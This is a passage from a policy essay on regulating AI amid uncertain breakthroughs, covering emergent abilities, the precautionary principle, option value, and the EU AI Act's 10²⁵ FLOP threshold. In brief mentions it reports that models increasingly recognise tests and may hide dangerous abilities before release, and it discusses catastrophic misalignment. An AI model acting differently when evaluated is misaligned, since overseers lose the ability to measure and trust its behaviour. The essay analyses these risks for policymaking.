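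Uncertainty about the rate of breakthroughs somewhat lowers the chance of at least one in twenty years. If the average gap is equally likely to be five years or fifty, that chance is 98% in the first case and 33% in the second, or 66% overall. Breakthroughs can also cluster, because one discovery often makes another possible, and this lowers the chance too. If they come in pairs, with a pair every twenty years on average, the long-run rate is still one breakthrough every ten years, but the chance of at least one in twenty years falls from 86% to 63%.

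Breakthroughs also differ enormously in size. Physics World's *In search of the black swans* reports that the returns on new drugs and on university patents follow a power law, meaning a few are far larger than the rest. If AI breakthroughs are similar, we could know how many will come and still know little about how much they'll change. Many will also be irrelevant to a given law. If only a quarter affect the assumption a law depends on, relevant breakthroughs will come forty years apart on average, and the chance of at least one in twenty years is 39%.

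That last adjustment strengthens the case for a narrow rule. At a constant rate, a relevant breakthrough is more likely than not within twenty years only if the average gap between such breakthroughs is shorter than 29 years. For a rule with one modest assumption about AI, the gap may well be longer. But if a rule assumes a particular training method, a high cost and a small number of developers, a breakthrough that changes any one of these could make it out of date.

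### How often other technologies jumped

Past technologies give some idea of how often progress is abrupt. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts, which also surveys AI researchers, looked for sudden jumps in other fields as a starting point for estimates about AI. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a new machine raised it by fifty at once, the jump would be about fifty years.

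*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, each clearly added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Another five each added between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the best-fitting line by at least ten years, but the earlier records were too unclear to show that anything remarkable had happened.

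A very large technological jump may have little immediate effect, and lasting benefits may have to wait for a more reliable version. Before the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, messages crossed the ocean by ship, and ships had been getting faster very slowly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in technological progress* estimates that the cable brought a jump equal to 2,085 years of earlier progress in the time it took to send a short message across the ocean. The cable failed within about a month, and a second in 1866 counted as a jump of another 1,335 years.

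These counts show that sudden jumps happen, but much less often than once a decade in any single measure. They don't give a rate for AI, because some of the records cover centuries and AI Impacts was searching for jumps, so its trends may contain more of them than a random sample would. Many breakthroughs never appear as a jump. The transformer's first result was a small improvement in translation, and somebody watching only the test scores would have had no reason to pick it out.

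A smooth trend can also seem sudden to people who check it only occasionally. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, the slower of METR's two figures, it grows more than a hundredfold in four years. A legislature that reviewed AI once every four years would find a very different technology each time, even if progress were steady.

### Abilities that appear as models grow

Models sometimes seem to gain abilities suddenly just by getting larger, without any new idea. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models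 showed the same rise at about 10²³ FLOP. *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy* (Macgillivray, 2024) uses this kind of jump in arithmetic to argue that scientists can't say which abilities AI will gain over the next few generations.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Many tests give no credit unless the whole answer is correct. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, that chance rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

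When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers to arithmetic problems, most of the sudden jumps in performance disappeared. Larger test sets also showed that small models did slightly better than chance. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, one that required an exact match and one that marked multiple-choice answers right or wrong. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a suitable scoring method.

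The reply shows that many of these improvements were gradual, but harm often depends on an all-or-nothing result. One wrong line may make a program for breaking into a network useless, and one bad step may ruin a laboratory procedure. For a regulator worried about such uses, the score that jumps may be the one that matters. The smoother score is a useful warning if testers are already measuring it for the dangerous task and know roughly what level is enough to complete it.

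Later research has supported parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when measured with continuous metrics. Schaeffer and other colleagues (2024) found one reason particular abilities were still hard to predict from a model's size. A multiple-choice score depends on the probability the model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one, and those probabilities fluctuate as models grow.

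Snell and colleagues had more success in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability to do it appear earlier, and used the pattern to predict when larger models would gain that ability without the extra training. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times as much training compute. The largest training runs grew by roughly that much each year in the early 2020s. A developer could use a year's warning to prepare safeguards, but a legislature would need far longer to pass a law.

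None of these methods covers abilities that come from using an existing model differently. In 2022, when researchers gave Google's largest PaLM model examples with the reasoning written out, its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%, with no change to the model itself. A regulator who had recorded the lower score the week before would have underestimated what the model could do.

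### When AI does the research

AI now does part of the work that leads to breakthroughs in AI, which probably makes them more frequent, because more researchers, human or artificial, can try more ideas. If AI doubled a rate of one breakthrough every ten years, the chance of at least one in two years would rise from 18% to 33%. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is consistent with such a change but isn't direct evidence of it, since many small improvements could have the same effect as a few large ideas.

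The rate of breakthroughs may rise by less than the amount of research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI researchers would also share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, so if they made a thousand times as many proposals, the number of tests would probably increase by less.

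If breakthroughs became more frequent, their number would be easier to predict, but their content would not. At a rate of one every ten years, the expected number over twenty years is two, with a typical error of 1.4. At ten a year, it is 200, with a typical error of 14, or 7% of the total. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year, but not which ones. Forecasters may also be able to predict that fields with checkable answers will change first. Popper's argument, which he applied to both scientists and calculating machines, still applies to predicting what the new methods will be.

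AI research could also shorten the time between predicting a breakthrough and achieving it. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction nine years before anyone produced one. An AI system that can describe a new training method in enough detail to predict its success may be able to start testing it the same day. This resembles MacIntyre's example, in which a forecaster invents the wheel by describing it.

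Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of sudden gains is how much AI is speeding up AI research. They say that if AI systems automate more than half of AI research, governments should revise plans that assume slow progress. They also warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. Leading laboratories are best placed to measure how much of their research AI is doing, but Sarma and colleagues think competition and fear of regulation may make the laboratories reluctant to share the figures.

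## What the precautionary principle asks when the danger is unknown

Lawmakers have to choose rules for AI without knowing which breakthroughs will come. The precautionary principle is the best-known guide to acting under that kind of uncertainty. It arose partly in response to regulators who disregarded possible harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, until they were proven, which was often too late to prevent severe damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that people have since turned "better safe than sorry" into so many rules that it makes sense to speak of several precautionary principles. The choice between them matters for AI because some apply only to dangers that have already been identified.

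### Rio, Brussels and Wingspread

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. When the environment faces "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. Principle 15 rules out only that reason, so a government that does nothing because every measure costs too much still complies.

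The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) extends the idea to human, animal and plant health and adds a procedure. Officials must first identify a potentially harmful effect, then obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. They may invoke the principle only if the risk is still too uncertain to determine. Any measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, consistent with similar measures, and based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. It is also provisional, but its end depends on scientific progress rather than a set date. Funding research or deciding to do nothing can count as a precautionary response.

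The Commission considered slow harms as well as sudden ones. It argued that if an effect will not appear for ten or twenty years, governments can reduce the risk only at the time of exposure, which means acting immediately. That reasoning suits a chemical already in the water supply, but exposure to an AI model that nobody has built is itself in the future, so the case for acting now depends on how long the preparations take.

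Stronger versions of the principle put the burden of proof on the people proposing an activity. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed in 1998, at a meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, that it should fall there. The more reasonable reading is that proponents must show safety to some agreed standard, as EU law already requires for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Critics often take it to mean proving complete safety, which nobody can do. Requiring proponents to meet a standard gives companies a reason to investigate their products, whereas a company whose product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise may prefer not to know whether it is harmful.

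The Commission refused to make this reversal a general rule and left it to case-by-case decisions. General-purpose AI shows why a general rule would be hard to apply. A drug company tests a medicine for a stated use, but a general-purpose model has no complete list of uses, so its developer can't test for every harm that might follow. A burden of proof is therefore workable only if it specifies the harm.

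### When a precaution is worth its cost

If lawmakers know the relevant probability, they can manage without any special principle. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and has a chance *p* of preventing a loss *L*. On average it saves *p* × *L*, so it is worth taking when:

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

For example, suppose that testing new models for one particular danger costs $1 billion over twenty years, and that the disaster it might prevent would cost $500 billion. The threshold is then 1/500, or 0.2%. Because testing will not always work, *p* is smaller than the chance of the disaster. If the disaster has a 2% chance and testing would stop it a quarter of the time, *p* is 0.5% and the average saving is $2.5 billion. If testing would stop it only one time in twenty, *p* is 0.1% and the average saving is $0.5 billion, which is less than the testing costs.

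Many precautions that meet this criterion will look wasteful afterwards. With *p* at 0.5%, the testing prevents nothing 199 times out of 200, and a government that judged the testing by its results would probably cancel it.

The formula needs a correction if the precaution itself adds a chance *q* of an equally large loss. The precaution is then worth taking only when (p − q) × L exceeds *c*. With *p* at 0.5% and *q* at 0.4%, the testing is not worth doing.

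The formula also fails when people treat a loss as infinitely bad, as some do with human extinction. The threshold then falls to zero, and even the smallest chance of that loss justifies any expense to prevent it. But someone can usually imagine a way the precaution itself might lead to extinction, so the same reasoning would justify any expense to prevent the precaution.

### When nobody can estimate the chance

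In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities this arithmetic requires. Car insurers have records of past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

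Suppose estimates of *p* for the testing programme run from 0.01% to 1%, a range that includes the 0.2% threshold. The ordinary average of the two extremes is about 0.5%, which favours testing, but the geometric mean, which treats each factor of ten alike, is 0.1%, which does not. The government has no evidence about which average to use.

The missing probability matters only for precautions that cost between $50 million and $5 billion. Cheaper ones pass even on the lowest estimate, and more expensive ones fail even on the highest.

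For these cases, decision theorists have proposed rules that need no probabilities. Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret measures how far each outcome falls short of the best one achievable in the same circumstances, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The table applies both rules to the testing programme, with losses in billions of dollars.

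| Choice | Testing would prevent a disaster | No disaster either way | Disaster either way | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1 | 1 | 501 | 501 | 1 |
| Don't test | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 499 |

Under maximin, the government would not test, because the worst outcome is a disaster that happens after it has also paid for the tests, whereas under minimax regret it would. Neither result is much of a guide, because maximin would rule out any precaution that might fail, and minimax regret would justify any precaution that could conceivably avert a loss of more than twice its cost, however unlikely it was to do so.

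The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) therefore limits maximin to cases where it seems reasonable, using conditions he adapted from John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, there are four:

1. Nobody has reliable knowledge of the probabilities.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept.
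4. All the outcomes they consider are realistic.

A ban on advanced AI fails the second condition because people care a great deal about what they might gain from AI, such as better medicine. A testing requirement gives up much less, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum, since a disaster could still happen. Few decisions about AI meet all four conditions. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel argues more broadly that the conditions make the choice so easy that even rules that usually conflict with maximin would agree with it. The conditions therefore give no guidance in harder cases, which make up most of AI policy.

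A government can still have a good reason to spend more than the formula allows. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) distinguishes two grounds for focusing on bad outcomes. The first is to act as if unknown probabilities were unfavourable. The second, which Buchak considers the better basis for precaution, is to give bad outcomes extra weight in the decision. Officials who take the second approach can say openly that they are paying extra to avoid a catastrophe, without exaggerating how likely it is.

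### Sunstein's charge of paralysis

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the Rio version as sensible. He criticizes the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that because regulation creates risks too, this version forbids every option, including doing nothing.

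Sunstein illustrates this with arsenic in American drinking water. A stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year or more than a hundred. But expensive regulation can also cause deaths by making people poorer, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. He quotes estimates of one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory spending, without endorsing any of them. At those rates, the stricter limit would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. Anyone who wanted to avoid every possible risk to life would have to reject both the old limit and the new one.

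AI presents the same difficulty. Withholding a model that finds flaws in software stops a criminal from using it to break into a hospital's network, but it also stops the hospital from using it to repair the network first.

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein has attacked an unusually extreme version of the principle. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. That reply is fair, but it doesn't help when a precaution carries a serious threat of its own. Steel points out that requiring stronger evidence of a threat is not enough either, because the precaution's side effects may meet that standard too.

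Steel's solution is a requirement he calls consistency. Each version of the principle specifies a harm, a precaution, and how much evidence of the harm is enough to justify the precaution. A regulator may use a version only if that version does not also recommend against its own precaution. Among the precautions that meet this requirement, Steel prefers the less costly ones.

The rule "if AI might possibly cause a catastrophe, ban it" fails because a ban might possibly cause one too, for instance by depriving researchers of a tool they need to stop a pandemic. The rule "if tests show that a model helps novices make a biological weapon, its developer must add safeguards" avoids this problem, unless somebody has equally strong evidence that the safeguards would cause a comparable disaster.

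AI companies applied a weaker standard in 2025, adding safeguards because tests could not rule out such help. A critic could answer that nobody can rule out that the safeguards obstruct vaccine research either. One remedy is to narrow the precaution by giving vetted researchers access to what the safeguards block.

Sunstein's objection therefore defeats the strong version but not precaution in general, and it requires regulators to look for the dangers in their own measures. He later added that the weak version is trivial because nobody really demands certainty before acting, but opponents of regulation have often cited a lack of proof, which suggests that some people do. Steel also thinks that even the weak version rules out any decision method that gives no answer when probabilities are unknown. A legislature that refused to act on AI until experts agreed on the chance of disaster would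 therefore violate the weak version.

### What waiting can teach

If an action can't be undone, delaying it until more is known may have value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for land development. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest case, in which an owner can build on a piece of land now or decide next year, after learning what the land is worth in its natural state.

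Publishing a model's files is a close parallel, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose publishing brings $10 million in benefits this year. After that, there is an 80% chance the model proves safe and brings another $60 million, and a 20% chance it proves dangerous and costs $200 million. The later effects average a gain of $8 million (48 minus 40), so publishing now is worth $18 million, while never publishing is worth nothing. On this comparison, the developer should publish.

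But if a year of study would reveal which kind of model it is, the developer can wait and publish only a safe one. That gives up this year's $10 million and is worth $48 million on average. Option value is the difference between choosing after the facts are in and choosing on averages:

option value = average of the best later choices − best choice based on averages = 48 − 8 = $40 million

Waiting is better as long as the first year's benefit is below $40 million. If it were $50 million, publishing now would be worth $58 million and would be the right decision despite the danger. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) emphasise in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong.

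The argument also depends on learning something during the delay. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the uncertainty. Fisher and Hanemann add that if people can learn only by going ahead, the case for going ahead to some extent is stronger. With AI, a laboratory can test whether a model writes malicious code before anyone outside has access, but only real use will show what criminals do with it. A developer that offers the model through its own servers can learn some of this and still withdraw the model.

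Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when patients die before a treatment arrives. A law can be hard to undo once companies have built their business around it, so option value is also a reason to include review clauses. Option value varies in size, and the OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

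### Acting before the evidence is in

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma facing regulators of any new technology. Early on, they can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission which, in the early years of motoring, thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. He advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct.

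Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" and explain why evidence about AI may be unusually slow to arrive. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Meanwhile, the technology spreads quickly. By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Regulators may therefore have less time than they had with cars.

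Acting on incomplete evidence means accepting false alarms. Scientists usually design their tests to avoid reporting effects that do not exist, even if they miss some real ones for a while. Many defenders of precaution want regulators to risk false alarms rather than miss real dangers, because wrongly declaring a substance safe can be disastrous.

Even a good test can raise many false alarms. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and that a test flags 9 of them along with about 50 (5%) of the harmless ones. Only 9 of the 59 alarms, or 15%, are real. By the *c/L* rule, holding back every flagged model is worthwhile only if each delay does less than about 15% of the harm that one dangerous model would do. A two-week delay to prevent a catastrophe easily meets that condition, but a two-year delay to prevent some extra spam probably doesn't.

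Toxicologists handle a similar problem with a safety margin. They typically set the limit for people at a hundredth of the dose that seems acceptable in animals. That margin lasts because a chemical's toxicity stays the same, but AI's abilities change. If a regulator set a limit a hundred times below the dangerous task length, and AI's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, models at the limit would reach the dangerous length in two years.

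False alarms also do harm that is hard to measure. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Safety rules can reduce trust in government as well as weaken competition. Narayanan and Kapoor say many independent opponents of California's AI safety bill objected mainly because they found the justification unconvincing and thought the state was exceeding its authority.

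Supporters of precaution can include rough estimates of lost benefits and weaker competition in *c*. Loss of trust is harder to include, because each false alarm may make the public less willing to accept the next warning. This objection remains, and it is a reason to prefer a few well-explained precautions to a long list of speculative ones.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society for harm than limit who can have powerful AI. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is really zero and further research could settle the matter. For example, astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more observations resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor say catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system does disastrous things that nobody intended, is also speculative. They argue that a system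 with bad judgement would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

They recommend resilience against such risks, meaning the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Measures include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for hospitals and power companies in finding flaws in their software. Companies that make synthetic DNA could also screen orders more carefully, which would be useful whether or not a terrorist had used AI. Limits on access, by contrast, may fail completely if one model leaks.

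Kapoor and Narayanan are right that many of these measures are worthwhile on almost any view of AI. The measures are also precautionary in the Rio sense, since governments would pay for them before anyone had proved the harm. The disagreement is about restrictions, where the essay's argument is weaker in several places. The claim that bad systems will fail early assumes that a system behaves in minor jobs as it will in major ones, which is less certain because some models can recognise a test. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Speed of adoption matters less for misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

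They also recommend cautiously promoting open models while staying ready to change course. That readiness would help least if a published model turned out to be dangerous, because a government can end a subsidy but can't withdraw the model.

In their later essay, they are more open to restrictions. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified and that limits on access may help in the short run, though they expect these limits to gain a few months at most. Those months would be valuable if defenders used them to repair their systems, because resilience takes time to build. Their objection holds against long-term restrictions that governments adopt as a substitute for that work.

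Kapoor and Narayanan give a reason not to assume current models. They warn that if limits on access are the main defence, a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo them. Resilience measures can also depend on what current models can do. A DNA company that screens orders against a list of known pathogens is not prepared for an AI system that designs a new one.

### From precaution to models nobody has seen

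The European Commission's first condition for applying the precautionary principle is that somebody has identified a potentially harmful effect. Biological weapons meet this condition even if the AI model that might help to make them does not exist yet, so precaution can justify binding duties concerning known harms from future models. Harms that nobody has thought of do not meet it, and Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic would also exclude them. For these harms, precaution justifies research and monitoring, which might identify them.

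Within those limits, a lawmaker can treat the wording of a rule as a precaution and apply the *c/L* test to it. Suppose a legislature wants to prevent AI from helping novices make biological weapons. A narrow rule would cover only chatbots, because those are the systems the legislature knows. A broad rule would cover any AI system that gives such help, so more developers would have to run checks, at an extra cost of $1 billion over twenty years. If the disaster would again cost $500 billion, the threshold is 0.2%.

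Suppose, as before, that a relevant breakthrough has a 39% chance of arriving within twenty years. Suppose also that, if it arrives, there is a 5% chance that a system outside the narrow rule would lead to the disaster, and a 20% chance that the broad rule would prevent it. Multiplying the three gives a *p* of 0.39%, so the broad rule is worth its cost. But if the legislature would amend the narrow rule in time in half of these cases, *p* drops to just under 0.2%, and the broad rule is not quite worth its cost.

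These probabilities are invented, so the earlier warnings about guessing them still apply. The result depends much less on them when the precaution is cheap. If the broad wording added only $100 million in costs, it would pass the test even if the legislature amended the narrow rule in time nine times out of ten. A ban on every kind of system that the drafters had not foreseen might cost $50 billion in lost benefits, so it would pass only if *p* were more than 10%, about 25 times the figure in this example.

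## Laws that assumed the models of their day

The European Union had to choose between a narrow rule and a broad one while drafting the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and designed it for AI systems that each had a known purpose. By the time the Act became law in 2024, legislators had added a chapter on models without a known purpose and set a numerical threshold for the most powerful models, close to the size of the largest that existed in 2023.

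Technology had already overtaken EU laws in other fields. *LLMs meet the AI Act* (Pagallo, 2025) gives two examples, each of which lasted about ten years. A 2000 directive on electronic money became obsolete when services such as PayPal introduced new ways to pay, and the EU replaced it in 2009. Aviation rules from 2008 gave national authorities a large role in regulating drones, which fragmented the system, so the EU introduced common rules in 2018.

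### Sorting systems by intended purpose

Under the 2021 proposal, the legal duties that applied to a system depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider (the company supplying it) specified in the instructions and sales material. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, providers would have to manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. Providers of chatbots mostly had to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine. There were no new duties for other systems, such as spam filters.

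This approach suits software built for one task. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the developer of such a system knows what counts as a correct answer, can hold back part of the data for testing, and can measure the errors. An auditor can repeat the test, or check whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than men. The rule also applies equally to every technique, so a provider can't avoid it by switching to another kind of algorithm.

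A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, point out that such a model by definition has no specific purpose that would place it in a risk category. Suppose a company sells a language model for general office work, and an employer uses it to rank job applicants. The company never intended the model for hiring, so it has no high-risk duties. The employer has those duties, but it didn't build the model and can't say what data went into it.

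Neither simple solution works well. If the law treated the model as high-risk because someone might use it for hiring, the company would have to meet the same requirements for millions of harmless uses. But exempting the model would leave the only company able to fix its faults with no duty to do so. The proposal's list of high-risk uses also left out some dangers. It covered areas such as education, employment and policing, but not asking a chatbot how to grow a pathogen.

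### Two accounts of how the Act changed

Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. Parliament was then still working out its position on a draft law that did not provide for such systems.

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, disputes this. In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute and others told the Commission in a public consultation that the draft did not address general-purpose AI. That November, Slovenia, which was chairing the Council of member states' governments, suggested that such systems might need separate treatment. France developed the idea when it took over the chair in 2022. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The position included some duties for providers of general-purpose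 systems, which ChatGPT can hardly have prompted.

ChatGPT made general-purpose AI an urgent subject. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed tiered duties for the models themselves. The subject became one of the most disputed in the final negotiations, which ended on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. Under the agreement, providers of general-purpose models must supply technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers have fewer duties. Providers of the most capable models, open or closed, must also test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack.

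Uuk concludes that the process adapted as it should have. He works for the Future of Life Institute, which issued one of the 2021 warnings and helped shape these provisions, so he has a stake in their success. But the dates support him on the main point, that people saw the gap by reading the text, without needing a product to expose it.

Much also depended on luck, because the Act was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared and legislators could easily add a chapter. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the Act would already have been in force for four months, probably with the Council's milder duties or none. Uuk's history is therefore good evidence that a legislature can adapt a bill, but weaker evidence for laws already in force.

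### The line at 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act uses training compute to decide which models need the stricter duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect society as a whole. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold by a delegated act.

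The United States set its threshold ten times higher. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed and before technical progress had much time to make the thresholds outdated.

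Developers can estimate which side of a line a model will fall on before they start training it. A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU line. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU line therefore covered the strongest model its negotiators knew, but the American line was too high to cover it.

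### How quickly the line goes out of date

A fixed line stays in the same place while the compute needed for a given ability falls. If better algorithms reduce that compute by a factor of *g* every year, a model as capable as one that once needed 10²⁵ FLOP will need, after *t* years:

10²⁵ / gᵗ

Threefold a year is a reasonable working assumption for *g*, with a plausible range from two to six. The table shows how much training compute would then be enough for the same ability.

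| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²² |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 6 times | 5 × 10²² | 1 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a developer can match the original model after five years with about 1/240 of the compute. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10,000 chips 29 days if each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Five years later, 100 of the same chips could train a matching model in 12 days. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, the cost drops from about $14 million to $57,000, and cheaper chips would reduce it further.

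The table's five-year results differ by a factor of about 240 between the slowest and fastest rates, so a legislature can't simply write a schedule of future reductions into the law. Recent data don't narrow the range much. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain examined could come from better methods or more compute, and the published figures don't separate the two.

If the formula's threefold yearly gains in efficiency continued until 2046, the same ability would take 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is seven seconds of work for one chip, so the gains must slow down well before then. But even if efficiency stopped improving after five years, the compute threshold would be about 240 times too high for the remaining fifteen.

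The threshold also becomes too broad over time, because developers keep training larger models. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, as it did in the early 2020s, the largest models would be at a thousand times the threshold after five years, and many unremarkable models would exceed it too.

A regulator who wants to correct the threshold must therefore decide which models it should cover. To cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall by a factor of three each year, but to cover only the newest and least understood models, it has to rise by a factor of four. After five years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 250,000. Covering only the newest models is easier to defend if society has had time to prepare for older abilities, for example by repairing the software flaws that earlier models could find. It is harder to defend for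 biological weapons, since a pathogen that was dangerous in 2024 will probably still be dangerous in 2029.

### What the count leaves out

Even without gains in training efficiency, a developer can produce a strong model with little training compute by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one's answers. Suppose the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one takes 10²⁴. The small model may learn much of what the large one can do, but its own training uses only a tenth of the compute at the EU threshold. The developer may not own the large model, since anyone with access to it can collect its answers. A regulator could count the compute used to train both models, but would first have to find out where the small model's training data came from.

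Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses when it answers. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem on 5% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a computer can check the results. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The extra attempts change neither the model nor its legal status. Repeated attempts help less on most problems, because they tend to fail for the same reasons and many answers are hard to check. Still, Bengio and colleagues report that extra computing at the time of use brings particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

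The EU count treats all training operations equally, including those used for reinforcement learning, which may add far more ability per operation. Epoch AI attributed the recent acceleration in capability to reasoning models, which benefit from both reinforcement learning and longer thinking. OpenAI released the first reasoning model nine months after EU negotiators had agreed on the threshold.

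One alternative is to measure how good the model is instead of how much compute went into training it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the plan, each laboratory would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until it got better at understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit doesn't need adjusting when a new algorithm gets the same result from a third of the compute, because the loss is the same.

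But a limit on loss has the same weakness as a compute threshold when it comes to reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries laboratories limited in pretraining would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then move quickly once the limit rose.

### Why regulators count compute anyway

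Wang and colleagues criticize technical thresholds in general but describe their advantages fairly. A compute threshold is concrete, so a company and a regulator can both calculate which side a model is on, whereas they could argue for months over whether it is "dangerous". The threshold exempts most developers, because few students or small firms can spend $14 million on one training run. It can also take effect before anyone has used the model. A law that punishes misuse applies only afterward, which is too late if the harm is a released pathogen.

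Compute's timing advantage is the hardest for the alternatives to match. Developers plan compute in advance because they have to reserve the chips and pay for them. They can test a model's abilities only once there is something to test, and they may discover new ones months after release.

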